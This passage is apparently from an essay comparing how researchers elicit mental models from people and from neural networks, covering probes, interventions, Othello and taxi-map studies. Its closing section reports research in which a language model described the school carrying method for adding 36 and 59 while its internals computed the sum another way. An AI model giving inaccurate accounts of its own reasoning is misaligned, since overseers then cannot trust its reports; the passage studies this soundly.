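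Liu and colleagues then gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make it more robust to its own small errors. When the network could use a long stretch of the planet's path, it fitted an ellipse to the path, as Kepler had done, but when it could use only the last few positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton had done. Experimenters cannot shorten a student's memory in this way to test how it affects the theory the student forms.

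Researchers can also question a network with fixed weights without any lasting change to it, and they can put each new question to a fresh copy. In contrast, Richardson and colleagues warned that eliciting a person's mental model distorts it. The wording of a question can still suggest an answer to a network, as it can to a person.

Looking inside a network does not settle what it has learned, however. Researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. In the Manhattan experiment, probes identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time, even in the networks with incoherent maps. But a probe can find information that the network does not use. To check whether the network uses it, researchers can alter the internal activity and see whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. The internal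 mechanisms of large networks are hard to understand, though, and Vafa and colleagues warned in 2025 that even a good account of them may not show how a network behaves on new data.

Researchers also need words for what a network represents, and human language may not have them. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks tended to treat different positions alike if the same next moves were legal in both. A human player would see two different boards, but the difference matters less for a network trained only to predict the next move. Kambhampati's robots avoid this difficulty because they plan with corridors and doors, which people already have words for.

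People's concepts also differ. Some people thought of electric current as water and others as a crowd, but people can ask each other what they mean. For networks, Merry and colleagues' requirements can conflict, because an explanation in the audience's language may be less accurate.

Asking an AI system to explain itself seems to be the closest parallel to interviewing a person, and both methods can produce inaccurate answers. A person may describe what they think they should do rather than what they actually do, as some process control operators seem to have done. A language model's explanations may be inaccurate for a different reason. It learns to explain itself largely from text written by people, who may use different methods.

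In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a language model from the AI company Anthropic added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

That explanation would pass Merry and colleagues' test of accuracy, because anyone who followed it would also get 95. The researchers knew it was wrong because they had looked inside the network. If a person had given the same explanation, the researchers would have had only indirect evidence to check it against, such as how long the person took and what mistakes they made on other sums.
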